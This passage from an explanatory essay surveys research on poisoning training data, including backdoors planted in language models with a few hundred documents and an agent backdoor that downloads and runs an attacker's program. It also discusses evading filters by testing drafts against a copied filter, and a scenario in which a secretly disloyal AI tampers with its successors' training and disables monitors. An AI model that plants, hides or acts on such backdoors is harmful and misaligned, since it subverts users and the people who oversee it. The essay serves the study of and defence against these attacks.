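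$$d\ge169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

the attacker can pick any parameters at all and find poisoned examples that keep training there once it arrives. Both rules stop the attacker from moving the aggregated gradient arbitrarily far, but this doesn't stop the attacker from choosing the final model.

### Why honest examples cancel out

In these models, the gradient from an example is a positive or negative multiple of its input $x$. Hoang assumes that honest inputs point in every direction equally often. In $d$ dimensions, a random unit vector has a component of only about $1/\sqrt d$ along any particular line. With a million parameters, only about a thousandth of each honest gradient's length therefore pulls the model back toward the right answer, and the rest mostly cancels out across examples.

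Every gradient pulls on the geometric median with the same force. If the $P$ poisoned examples have zero gradients at the attacker's target, they hold the median at zero unless the honest gradients together pull with a force greater than $P$. Hoang proves that the honest force is very probably at most $13H/\sqrt d$, of which $12H/\sqrt d$ covers the average pull and the rest allows for random fluctuation. The threshold is therefore $P = 13H/\sqrt d$. The argument for clipping is similar, because clipping also caps the force of each gradient.

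The proof requires at least 1,024 parameters and $H\ge6272\,d\ln d$, which is an enormous amount of data. But its constants are loose. For linear regression with exact labels, one can calculate the honest force directly, and the attacker succeeds against the geometric median when

$$P\ge\sqrt{H+\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{H^2}{d}}$$

In a large dataset the first term hardly matters, and the threshold becomes $d\ge0.64\,H^2/P^2$, about 265 times lower than Hoang's.

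| Poisoned share | Parameters, by Hoang's theorem | Honest examples the theorem requires | Parameters, by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13,700 | 820 million | 52 |
| 1% | 1.7 million | 150 billion | 6,200 |
| 0.1% | 169 million | 20 trillion | 640,000 |

When a model has far more parameters than examples, the first term dominates instead, and the attacker needs only about $\sqrt H$ poisoned examples, or about 1,000 when $H$ is one million.

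The theorem shows that training would stay at the attacker's target once there, but not that it would ever get there. It also assumes that inputs point in every direction equally often, which real inputs don't. Pictures of the digit 3, for example, resemble one another, so their gradients agree much more than random ones do and pull harder against the attacker.

### Hoang's experiments with smaller models

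If size is the problem, a developer could train a smaller model. Hoang tested this on artificial data with 5,000 honest examples, in which each input mattered a little less than the one before. The model used only the first $d$ inputs. The attacker sent forged gradients pointing away from the right answer, and the server combined the gradients with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean.

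Without poison, linear regression with the trimmed mean kept improving up to 5,000 inputs. With poison, the error fell at first, as the model gained useful inputs, and then rose until the model was worse than an untrained one. Two forged gradients among 5,002 seriously damaged the model under the trimmed mean. The coordinate-wise median withstood more, but Hoang still found serious damage with at most 50 forged gradients, less than 1% of the total. The best model size shrank as the number of forged gradients grew.

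The pattern was the same on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where a linear classifier of up to about 30,000 parameters sat on top of a fixed random layer. One or two forged gradients in each batch of 1,000 made the largest models perform very poorly.

These experiments are less closely related to the theorem than they seem. The theorem requires thousands of honest examples per parameter, while the artificial data had as few as one. With 4,500 inputs and 5,000 examples, the honest loss curves nearly 400 times less along its flattest direction than it does on average, so even a tiny error in the gradient can move the model a long way. This probably causes much of the damage at the largest sizes. The attacks also forged gradients rather than poisoning examples. In linear regression a poisoned example can imitate any gradient, but in the MNIST runs no picture could have produced the forged gradients,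 because the fixed layer's outputs always lie between 0 and 1.

### Untargeted poisoning of neural networks

Attempts to lower a neural network's general accuracy with a small amount of poisoned data have mostly had little success. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treated the attack as a game in which the attacker moves first and the developer responds by training on the mix of clean and poisoned data. The attacker knew the training data, the network and the training procedure, and used a second network to generate tens of thousands of poisoned examples at once.

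When the developer used no defence, adding 3% poisoned data lowered accuracy on MNIST by 2.8 points for logistic regression and by 1.1 points for a convolutional network. ResNet-18 lost 5.5 points on CIFAR-10.

A follow-up by Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared this poisoning with changing the parameters directly. The poisoned data had moved the convolutional network's parameter vector by 74% of its length and lowered accuracy by about one point. A direct change of 50%, in a direction chosen to do harm, lowered accuracy by 25 points. Much worse parameters therefore existed nearby, but training on the poisoned data did not reach them.

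Part of the reason is a minimum share of poison, which Lu and colleagues derived for classifiers. Training can settle at parameters $\theta$ only if the honest and poisoned gradients cancel there. In logistic regression, an example that the model already classifies correctly pushes the weights to grow, but only weakly, because a confident correct answer produces almost no gradient. However extreme its input, this push, measured as $-\langle\theta,g\rangle$, never exceeds about 0.28. If $G$ is the average honest gradient at the target, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones must be at least

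$$\frac{\langle\theta,G\rangle}{0.28}$$

For a target where $\langle\theta,G\rangle=0.028$, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, however the poisoned examples are designed. Linear regression has no such minimum, because a single example can produce a gradient of any size in any direction.

This result contradicts Hoang's claim that a single example can produce any gradient in logistic regression too. The error is in his proof, where the example doesn't produce the intended gradient. His threshold for the geometric median still holds, because it needs only examples with zero gradient at the target, and an input of all zeros gives a zero gradient. For clipping, the gradients of the poisoned examples have to offset those of the honest ones, so the theorem can't hold for every target in logistic regression.

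Hoang suggests, without a proof, that for neural networks the threshold grows in proportion to the number of classes. At 3% poison and ten classes, the threshold would be about two million parameters. ResNet-18 has around 11 million, yet it lost only 5.5 points under plain averaging. So either the rule does not hold for networks or the 2022 attack was far from the best possible. There is some support for the second explanation, since Lu and colleagues improved on their earlier attack in 2023 by targeting specific bad parameters.

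The attackers also had a harder task than Hoang's, because they had to choose their examples before training and predict how a network would respond. Hoang shows that suitable examples exist but doesn't address how an attacker would find them. There is little evidence that poisoning 1% or less of the training data can ruin a neural network, except in attacks that recompute the poison at every training step, which someone who only uploads data can't do.

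### A near-constant number of documents

Planting a backdoor takes far less poisoned data than ruining a model's general performance. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 to 260 billion training tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

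In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to control 0.27% of a widely used training set, about 1,700 times the share that was enough for the largest model.

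Because the experiments covered only three counts of poisoned documents, the number needed could still have risen from, say, 110 to 240 as the models grew. The learning curves are evidence against a large rise, because models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had seen determined the attack's success. Packing many of them into one batch made each a little less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

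The same was true of fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whatever the amount of clean data. According to the curve they fitted to these runs, a hundred times more clean data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five.

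### Why the count matters more than the share

A likely reason is that clean text rarely counteracts a backdoor. When an attacker wants to ruin a model's overall performance, every honest example works against the attack, so the result depends on the ratio of $P$ to $H$. But if a parameter matters only when the trigger appears, clean examples leave it alone while each poisoned example pushes it a little further, so its final value depends on the number of pushes and the learning rate. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any remaining dilution.

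Several of their results fit this account. Cutting the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Further training on unrelated clean text weakened the German backdoor only slowly. But 100 or more examples that contradicted it, by answering German questions in English, cut its success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

The models also kept their general abilities. On eight standard tests, the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of the clean one. The backdoor is therefore a different harm from the one El Mhamdi and colleagues described in 2018, in which an attacker uses the $\sqrt d$ leeway to push training into a bad minimum. A model with a backdoor can be at a very good minimum, as measured by its loss on ordinary text. The 250-document result is strong evidence that hidden behaviour is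 easy to plant, but it doesn't show whether so few documents could make a language model generally worse.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want from a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model to steal data, and that frontier models are much larger than any Souly and colleagues tested.

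Later fine-tuning studies mostly confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies a lot. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold near 50 for a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests, using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of one and eight billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often misbehaved without the trigger, so the backdoor was no longer hidden.

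Larger models may need less poisoned data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, small sets of added weights that developers train instead of the whole model. A seven-billion-parameter model learned a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, although many of these runs used a single random seed.

The most serious test so far concerns agents that run commands on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied fine-tuning, safety training and reinforcement learning without any poisoned data. The backdoor still made the finished agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

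When the trigger was ordinary text that the victim's own requests would contain, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 13.1% with the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant where the agent would read it, the largest model's figure was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so an agent that ran it in only 8% of attempts would score about 93%. The 92.7% figure therefore doesn't show that the agent obeyed the attacker nine times in ten, though even an 8% rate would be alarming in a system that many people use many times a day.

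They also tried less poison, using the rare string and one run of the largest model at each level. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the success rate was 1.4%. With about 500,000, it was 20%. The number of documents needed therefore depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do, and probably also on how much further training the behaviour has to survive.

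| Study | Behaviour after the trigger | Clean data | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | gibberish | 6–260 billion tokens | 250 enough, 100 not |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | switches to German | 1,000–100,000 examples | 50–90 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | complies with harmful requests | 1,000–10,000 examples | about 50 |
| *SilentCall* | calls a hidden tool | 795–3,181 examples | about 1,000 |
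| Hu and colleagues | runs an attacker's program | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 give 1.4% success, 500,000 give 20% |

### Defences against a few hundred documents

Filtering gets harder as the number of documents needed falls. If 250 documents are enough and 100 are not, a filter must catch more than 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents to stop an attack, or more than 99% of 25,000. A filter for garbled text would probably catch most of the documents that Souly and colleagues used, but it would do little against those of Hu and colleagues, whose most effective poison was ordinary prose. A filter could more easily recognise poison that imitated conversations with an assistant, but that poison worked much less well.

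Later clean training weakens a backdoor in some cases. Souly and colleagues removed the German backdoor almost completely from their 6.9-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on examples that contradicted the backdoor. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of the process. Their backdoor may have survived because nothing in the clean data contradicted it. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger or behaviour can't easily write examples that contradict it.

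In principle, robust aggregation could work better here than against larger poisoned shares. Suppose a 260-billion-token run uses 260,000 batches, each with 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens. The 250 poisoned documents would almost always land in different batches. A trimmed mean with $f=1$ would then discard the poisoned document's value for any parameter that no other document in the batch affects. But it would also discard the contributions of honest documents on equally rare subjects. Souly and colleagues did not test such a rule.

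Hu and colleagues put more hope in controlling what the finished agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to run a command, so the operator can confine it to a sealed environment, allow only approved commands, or have a person confirm risky ones. These measures don't require anyone to find the poison. They would offer much less protection against a coding agent that inserts subtle flaws into its code, because no single command would look suspicious. Nobody has yet shown that poisoned pretraining data can plant such behaviour as durably as a fixed command.

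## Whether very capable systems would still be easy to poison

The models in these experiments had little ability to assess their training data. A far more capable system might recognise poisoned data and discount it, which would make the problem temporary. El Mhamdi argued against this possibility near the end of his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, though he admitted that he had changed his mind three times in three months.

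A speaker at a conference on advanced AI found that most people he talked to there disagreed with him. They argued that a superintelligent system is better than humans at every task, and therefore at spotting poisoned data.

### The argument from deadlines

El Mhamdi answered that any real superintelligence would be "time constrained". His remarks amount to three premises:

1. Every learner, however capable, has to finish learning by some deadline.
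2. A deadline forces the learner to take shortcuts, including in how it checks its data.
3. Producing poison takes less computation than resisting it.

If all three are true, a system could outperform humans at everything and still be easy to poison.

El Mhamdi illustrated this with a thought experiment he had put to Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A superintelligence from Earth travels to a planet where intelligent life has emerged from electrical signals between clouds of plasma. The inhabitants learn that it is coming and agree to behave stupidly. The visitor collects its data and reports that the planet holds nothing but passive plasma. Lucas Perry, the interviewer, objected that a superintelligence would expect such a trick, since the two of them had just thought of it. El Mhamdi agreed that this was the obvious rebuttal but said the visitor would still have limited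 time to work out who was lying.

Deadlines and shortcuts imply only that some poison gets through. Whether poisoning is easy depends on whether it takes much less computation than resisting it, and El Mhamdi's evidence that it does came from unfinished work. He and a colleague had set up a game between a poisoner and a resilient learner, and he called the results so far "very depressing" because the poisoner's task took much less computation. EcoCloud, a research centre at his university, EPFL, repeated the remark in a summary that July without adding evidence. El Mhamdi does not appear to have published the game, so the claim needs support from other work.

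The opposing argument is also incomplete, because catching poison better than humans do may not be enough. When 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, a system that catches 99% of poisoned documents still fails against an attacker who submits 25,000, because 250 get through.

### What a deadline leaves time for

How much data a learner can check before its deadline depends on how much computation checking takes. Training a model on a document takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, because training also requires computing gradients. A filter model as large as the one in training could therefore process the whole dataset with about a third of the training computation, and a filter with a tenth as many parameters could do so with about 3%.

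Careful investigation takes far more computation. If a full-size filter also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning about where each 1,000-token document came from and what it might teach a model, this takes 3.7 times as much computation as the training run itself. Investigating only the 1% of documents that looked most suspicious on a first reading takes about 4% of the training computation. A developer with a deadline therefore has time to check everything once, but most documents get only a quick reading, and the attacker has to write poison that gets past it.

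A more capable filter extracts more information from a single reading of a document. But Perry asked whether attacks would grow more complex as fast as defences, and an attacker can write documents with the same model that a developer uses to read them.

Limited time is only part of the visitor's problem in the plasma story, because all the inhabitants are lying. Once half or more of a learner's sources are corrupt, no rule can recover the truth from those sources alone, however intelligent the learner is or however long it stays. The visitor needs evidence that the inhabitants don't control, such as physical traces of what they did before they knew it was coming. Intelligence would help it think of such evidence, and a deadline would limit how much it could collect.

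### Ability during training and afterwards

The visitor is also a finished system, so it can judge new data with abilities it already has. A model in training is in a worse position because its parameters start out random, and any ability to judge text that it later acquires comes from the same dataset that contains the poison.

Late in training, a model might correctly label a poisoned document if asked, but ordinary training doesn't include this check. Gradient descent moves the parameters toward predicting whatever text is in the batch, even text the model would have called suspicious. A developer could have a recent checkpoint score each document before the model trains on it, but early checkpoints would be useless for this.

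The developer therefore has to protect early training with another model, usually one it finished earlier. A new system's safety from poison depends on this predecessor's ability, and an attacker may have access to a model about as good. The predecessor may also have been compromised. If it has a backdoor that makes it approve any document containing a certain phrase, the attacker can use it to poison the new system, which can then filter data for the next one. Using several filters from different companies can reduce this risk, though companies that scrape the same web pages may share the same poison.

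A trained system could search its own training data for poison if the developer kept a copy. The search might reveal an attack but wouldn't undo it, and a backdoor in the system could distort the results. Capability helps least against attacks on pretraining. It helps most when a system keeps learning after its initial training, the case El Mhamdi describes, because the system can then evaluate new data before learning from it.

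### When honest people disagree

Even a perfect judge of text cannot always distinguish an attacker from an honest person with unusual views. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, state this as a limit on every method. Suppose $n$ users each send a vector of length at most $\Delta$, $f$ of the users are hostile, and the learner wants the average of the honest vectors. No method can guarantee an error smaller than

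$$\frac{f}{n-f}\,\Delta$$

The proof works like the one for the lower bound on the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. Here $f$ users send the opposite of everyone else's vector, and the learner cannot determine whether they are attackers or honest dissenters.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with a trillion parameters, where $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt d$ and one user in a thousand is hostile. The smallest achievable squared error is then about a million. Since $\Delta^2$ is a trillion, the error is only 0.1% of the length of the longest vector. An error of that size is serious only if honest users disagree so much that their vectors nearly cancel. If the honest average is only 0.1% of $\Delta$ long, the hostile users could cancel it. If honest users mostly agree, one hostile user in a thousand makes little difference, however many parameters the model has.

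The paper acknowledges that learning can be secure when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind. It argues that language is different, because people complete phrases such as "vaccines are" in different ways, and more text from each person doesn't remove the disagreement. This argument is convincing for opinions but less so for arithmetic or programming, where honest people mostly agree and a wrong answer stands out. A language model can also learn about a dispute without settling it, for example that tennis fans disagree about the greatest player, and which fans tend to name whom.

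The argument is weaker when it moves from averages to AI models. Finding an average is itself a learning problem, so the result for averages rules out any method that protects every learning problem. A particular model trained on particular data might still be safe. The paper's conclusion that large models "are bound to be dangerous" therefore goes further than its theorems.

### Whether attacking takes less computation

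Probability theory gives a more general argument that poisoning is easy. With any learning method, clean training may occasionally produce a bad outcome, such as a wrong answer to one particular question, when chance puts an unlucky selection of examples in the training set. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that an attacker who replaces roughly $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ examples can make any such outcome almost certain.

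Coin tosses show how changing a small fraction of outcomes can turn a typical sequence into a rare one. In 10,000 tosses, 5,100 or more heads come up only about 2% of the time. A typical sequence has close to 5,000 heads, so changing about 100 tails to heads is enough to reach 5,100, and 200 changes are enough for about 98% of sequences. With a million tosses, the equally rare result is about 501,000 heads, which a typical sequence reaches with 1,000 changes. The number of changes grows, but the share of tosses changed falls from 1% to 0.1%. The theorem extends this to training sets, where almost every set is a few replacements away from an unlucky one.

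The replacement examples all have correct labels, so a filter that removed every false statement would remove none of them. The attacker changes only which true examples the model sees. This weakens the idea that a superintelligence would simply spot the poison, because no single example would reveal it.

The 2018 proof shows that suitable replacements exist but not how to find them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave a method whose computation grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. The attacker reads the examples in order and estimates, at each one, how likely the bad outcome is if the remaining examples are random. In the simplified version of the attack:

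- If some example would raise that probability by at least about $1/\sqrt n$, the attacker substitutes it.
- Otherwise, if the example that arrived would lower the probability, the attacker replaces it with one that doesn't.
- Otherwise, the attacker leaves it alone.

If the bad outcome has probability $p$ without an attack and the attacker wants probability $q$, the average number of replacements is at most

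$$\frac{2}{p}\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{2}{1-q}}$$

For $q=99\%$, the formula gives:

| Probability without an attack | Replacements among 1 million examples | Replacements among 1 billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46,000 (4.6%) | 1.5 million (0.15%) |
| 1% | 460,000 (46%) | 15 million (1.5%) |
| 0.1% | no useful bound | 146 million (15%) |

Greater ability helps the defender here, because the attacker must make ten times as many replacements if the learner fails a tenth as often without an attack. But this advantage may be specific to this method, because an attacker with unlimited computing power needs only roughly $\sqrt n$ replacements even when the starting probability of failure is very small. For attacks that alter a finished model's inputs, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives efficient methods that work from much smaller starting probabilities.

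The poisoning method also requires too much computation to use on a large model, although it is called "efficient". To detect a change of $1/\sqrt n$ in a probability by sampling, the attacker has to run the training process on the order of $n$ times for each of the $n$ examples. With a million examples, that is about a trillion training runs. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that attackers need less computation than defenders.

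Attacks that exploit a particular weakness can take very little computation. Hoang notes that, against linear regression with the geometric median, the attacker can draw ordinary inputs at random and label each with the answer that the attacker's target model would give. Labeling each example takes one multiplication per parameter, and the inputs look exactly like honest ones. Writing a few hundred documents to plant a simple backdoor also takes almost no computation.

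Other results suggest the opposite. In 2024, Bouaziz and colleagues, including El Mhamdi, could test only small models because calculating pictures that would ruin a neural network took so much computation. Defenders also have efficient methods. Mahloujifar and colleagues point to robust estimators whose error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, and RandEigen, the fast spectral filter, takes about as long as plain averaging. These methods are consistent with the theorems about unlucky training sets, because they limit how far poison can move an estimate, while the theorems concern outcomes that were already possible without an attack.

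The claim that attacking takes less computation than defending is well supported for simple hidden behaviours but poorly supported for ruining a neural network in general. Even where it holds, the two sides rarely have equal resources. If resisting an attack takes 1,000 times as much computation as mounting it, a company with a million times the attacker's computing power still has enough to resist.

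### Backdoors that no test can find

A developer that can't keep all poison out might test the finished model instead. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such tests can fail completely. Their attacker trains the model, for example as a contractor, and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

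The contractor adds a check to an honestly trained model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the answer the contractor wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A customer who tests the model by querying it could distinguish it from the original only by forging a signature, which is computationally infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. In a second construction, the contractor follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. For certain simple models, this backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data.

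A much smarter inspector would do no better unless it could also break the cryptography. But these results have little bearing on data poisoning, since they assume the attacker controls the training process. Someone who only supplies documents would need gradient descent to learn signature checking from examples, and cryptographers design signatures to resist that kind of inference. The title of an October 2026 paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes the same distinction.

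A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, two of the researchers behind the 2022 result, showed this with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). The simplest case is a model $h$ that should compute a linear function. To get the answer for an input $x$, the user picks a random input $r$ and computes

$$h(x+r)-h(r)$$

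For a linear function, the answer for $x+r$ minus the answer for $r$, where $r$ is a random input, equals the answer for $x$. If $x$ contains a trigger, the trigger never reaches the model, because $x+r$ and $r$ each look random. A model that is wrong on 1% of random inputs then gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time, and repeating the calculation with new random inputs reduces that further.

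The method needs the correct answers to follow a known mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows such a pattern for language, where adding a random string to a question doesn't produce two other questions whose answers combine into the right one. So the result shows that an undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily permanent, but doesn't provide a defence for language models.

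### Models as filters

A filter model reads each document as an ordinary input, so attacks that fool trained models can also get poisoned documents past a filter. Greater ability has not prevented such attacks so far. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The attackers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against KataGo. Other Go programs had the same weakness, and letting KataGo search further ahead didn't remove it.

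*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also gives a good reason to doubt that such weaknesses are permanent. The Go program KataGo has obvious gaps, such as trouble with positions that require careful counting, and a system with a more general understanding might not have them. The essay estimates a 20% chance that researchers solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never do. These subjective estimates date from March 2023 and concern attacks on models that have already been trained.

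How well a filter works depends heavily on whether the attacker can test documents against it. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and the attacker has a copy, they can write 25,000 drafts, test them all, and publish only the 250 that pass, so the filter catches none of them. If the filter is secret, the attacker has to publish all 25,000 to get 250 past it. The developer would then have 24,750 rejected documents with something in common, which could be enough to find the other 250. Writing 25,000 documents with a language model is cheap, so keeping the filter secret matters more here than making it slightly better.

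### Knowing who supplied the data

A capable system can also investigate where a document came from. El Mhamdi suggested in the interview that recommendation systems could combine poisoning resilience with measures of reputation. He doubted that most online content about vaccines is accurate, so a platform could give more weight to the official accounts of medical institutions. He compared this to the US drug regulator, which relies on experts rather than a popular vote to evaluate new medicines. Weighting accounts this way removes the need for an honest majority, but someone has to choose the experts.

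Trusted sources produce too little text to train on alone. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that English Wikipedia has about four billion words and all the world's books about ten trillion, while a billion internet users write a thousand trillion words in a decade. Half of the training data for PaLM, a 2022 Google model, was social media conversations, and only 4% was Wikipedia. But trusted data can still be used to check the rest, since a reference set can be much smaller than a training set.

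The paper also recommends "proof of personhood", which would give each person one verifiable digital identity so that an attacker can't pose as thousands of people. In 2019, El Mhamdi treated fake accounts as a minor problem, giving the example of 20 malicious accounts among two billion. The 2022 paper notes that Facebook removed six billion fake accounts in 2019, and warns that AI-generated activity could soon put honest users in the minority. Verified identities would limit how many accounts an attacker has, but they wouldn't stop real people from lying.

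Hoang proposes grouping the data by source and applying a robust rule to one gradient per source. An attacker then gains nothing by publishing more documents from the same source. An honest source's gradient also averages over many examples, so it points more reliably in the right direction. He conjectures that the model size at which an attacker can take over rises in proportion to the number of examples per source. If so, with 1% of sources poisoned and 1,000 examples from each source, the threshold in his theorem would rise from about 1.7 million parameters to 1.7 billion. He also notes that disagreement among honest sources makes the attacker's task easier.

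### Preventing a catastrophic attack

The most serious version of the problem involves systems that help build their own successors. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from Forethought, an AI risk research organisation, considers an attacker who uses poisoned data to give a model a secret loyalty, so that it covertly serves one person's interests. If AI systems were doing nearly all AI research, the disloyal model could tamper with the training of later models so that they share its loyalty. The paper includes company insiders and misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers. A trigger that removes a model's safeguards would also be dangerous, because an attacker could use it to disable the AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

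The note sorts defences by how much a company controls:

| | Models audited after training | No one can swap the deployed model | Tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | yes | yes | yes |
| Plan B | yes | yes | no |
| Plan C | yes | no | no |

Forethought suspects that the leading companies were at Plan C in January 2026. Under Plan C an attacker doesn't need poison, because replacing the deployed model with a disloyal one is easier. Under Plan A the attacker has to get poison past the filters and leave it in a permanent record, which auditors can search later with better tools than the company had when it trained the model.

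To find out which defences work, the note proposes contests between a team that plants poison and a team that tries to catch it. The defenders fix their methods, the attackers improve theirs until they succeed, and then the defenders respond. In one possible attack, the attacker steals a copy of the model partway through training and fine-tunes it to be disloyal. The attacker then calculates how the copy's weights have changed and searches for innocent-looking documents whose gradients would change the original's weights in the same direction. Bouaziz and colleagues made their poisoned images on the same principle, which suggests that the search could work but would take a lot of computation on a large model.

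Some proposed defences don't require anyone to know the trigger. Defenders could plant ten backdoors of their own, train them away, and hope the attacker's backdoor disappears with them. They could also train the model to obey a master phrase that overrides all other triggers, and include that phrase whenever the model runs. Either approach could fail if the attacker's backdoor works differently from the practice ones. The note describes itself as rough. It treats data filtering as an open problem and doesn't report how much poison current filters catch.

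Forethought would put about 55% of new research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. It expects Plan A to be in place by the time poisoning attacks could be catastrophic, because capable AI would speed up the engineering needed to record all the data. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies may not have those records and would have to look for poison with only the finished model to examine.
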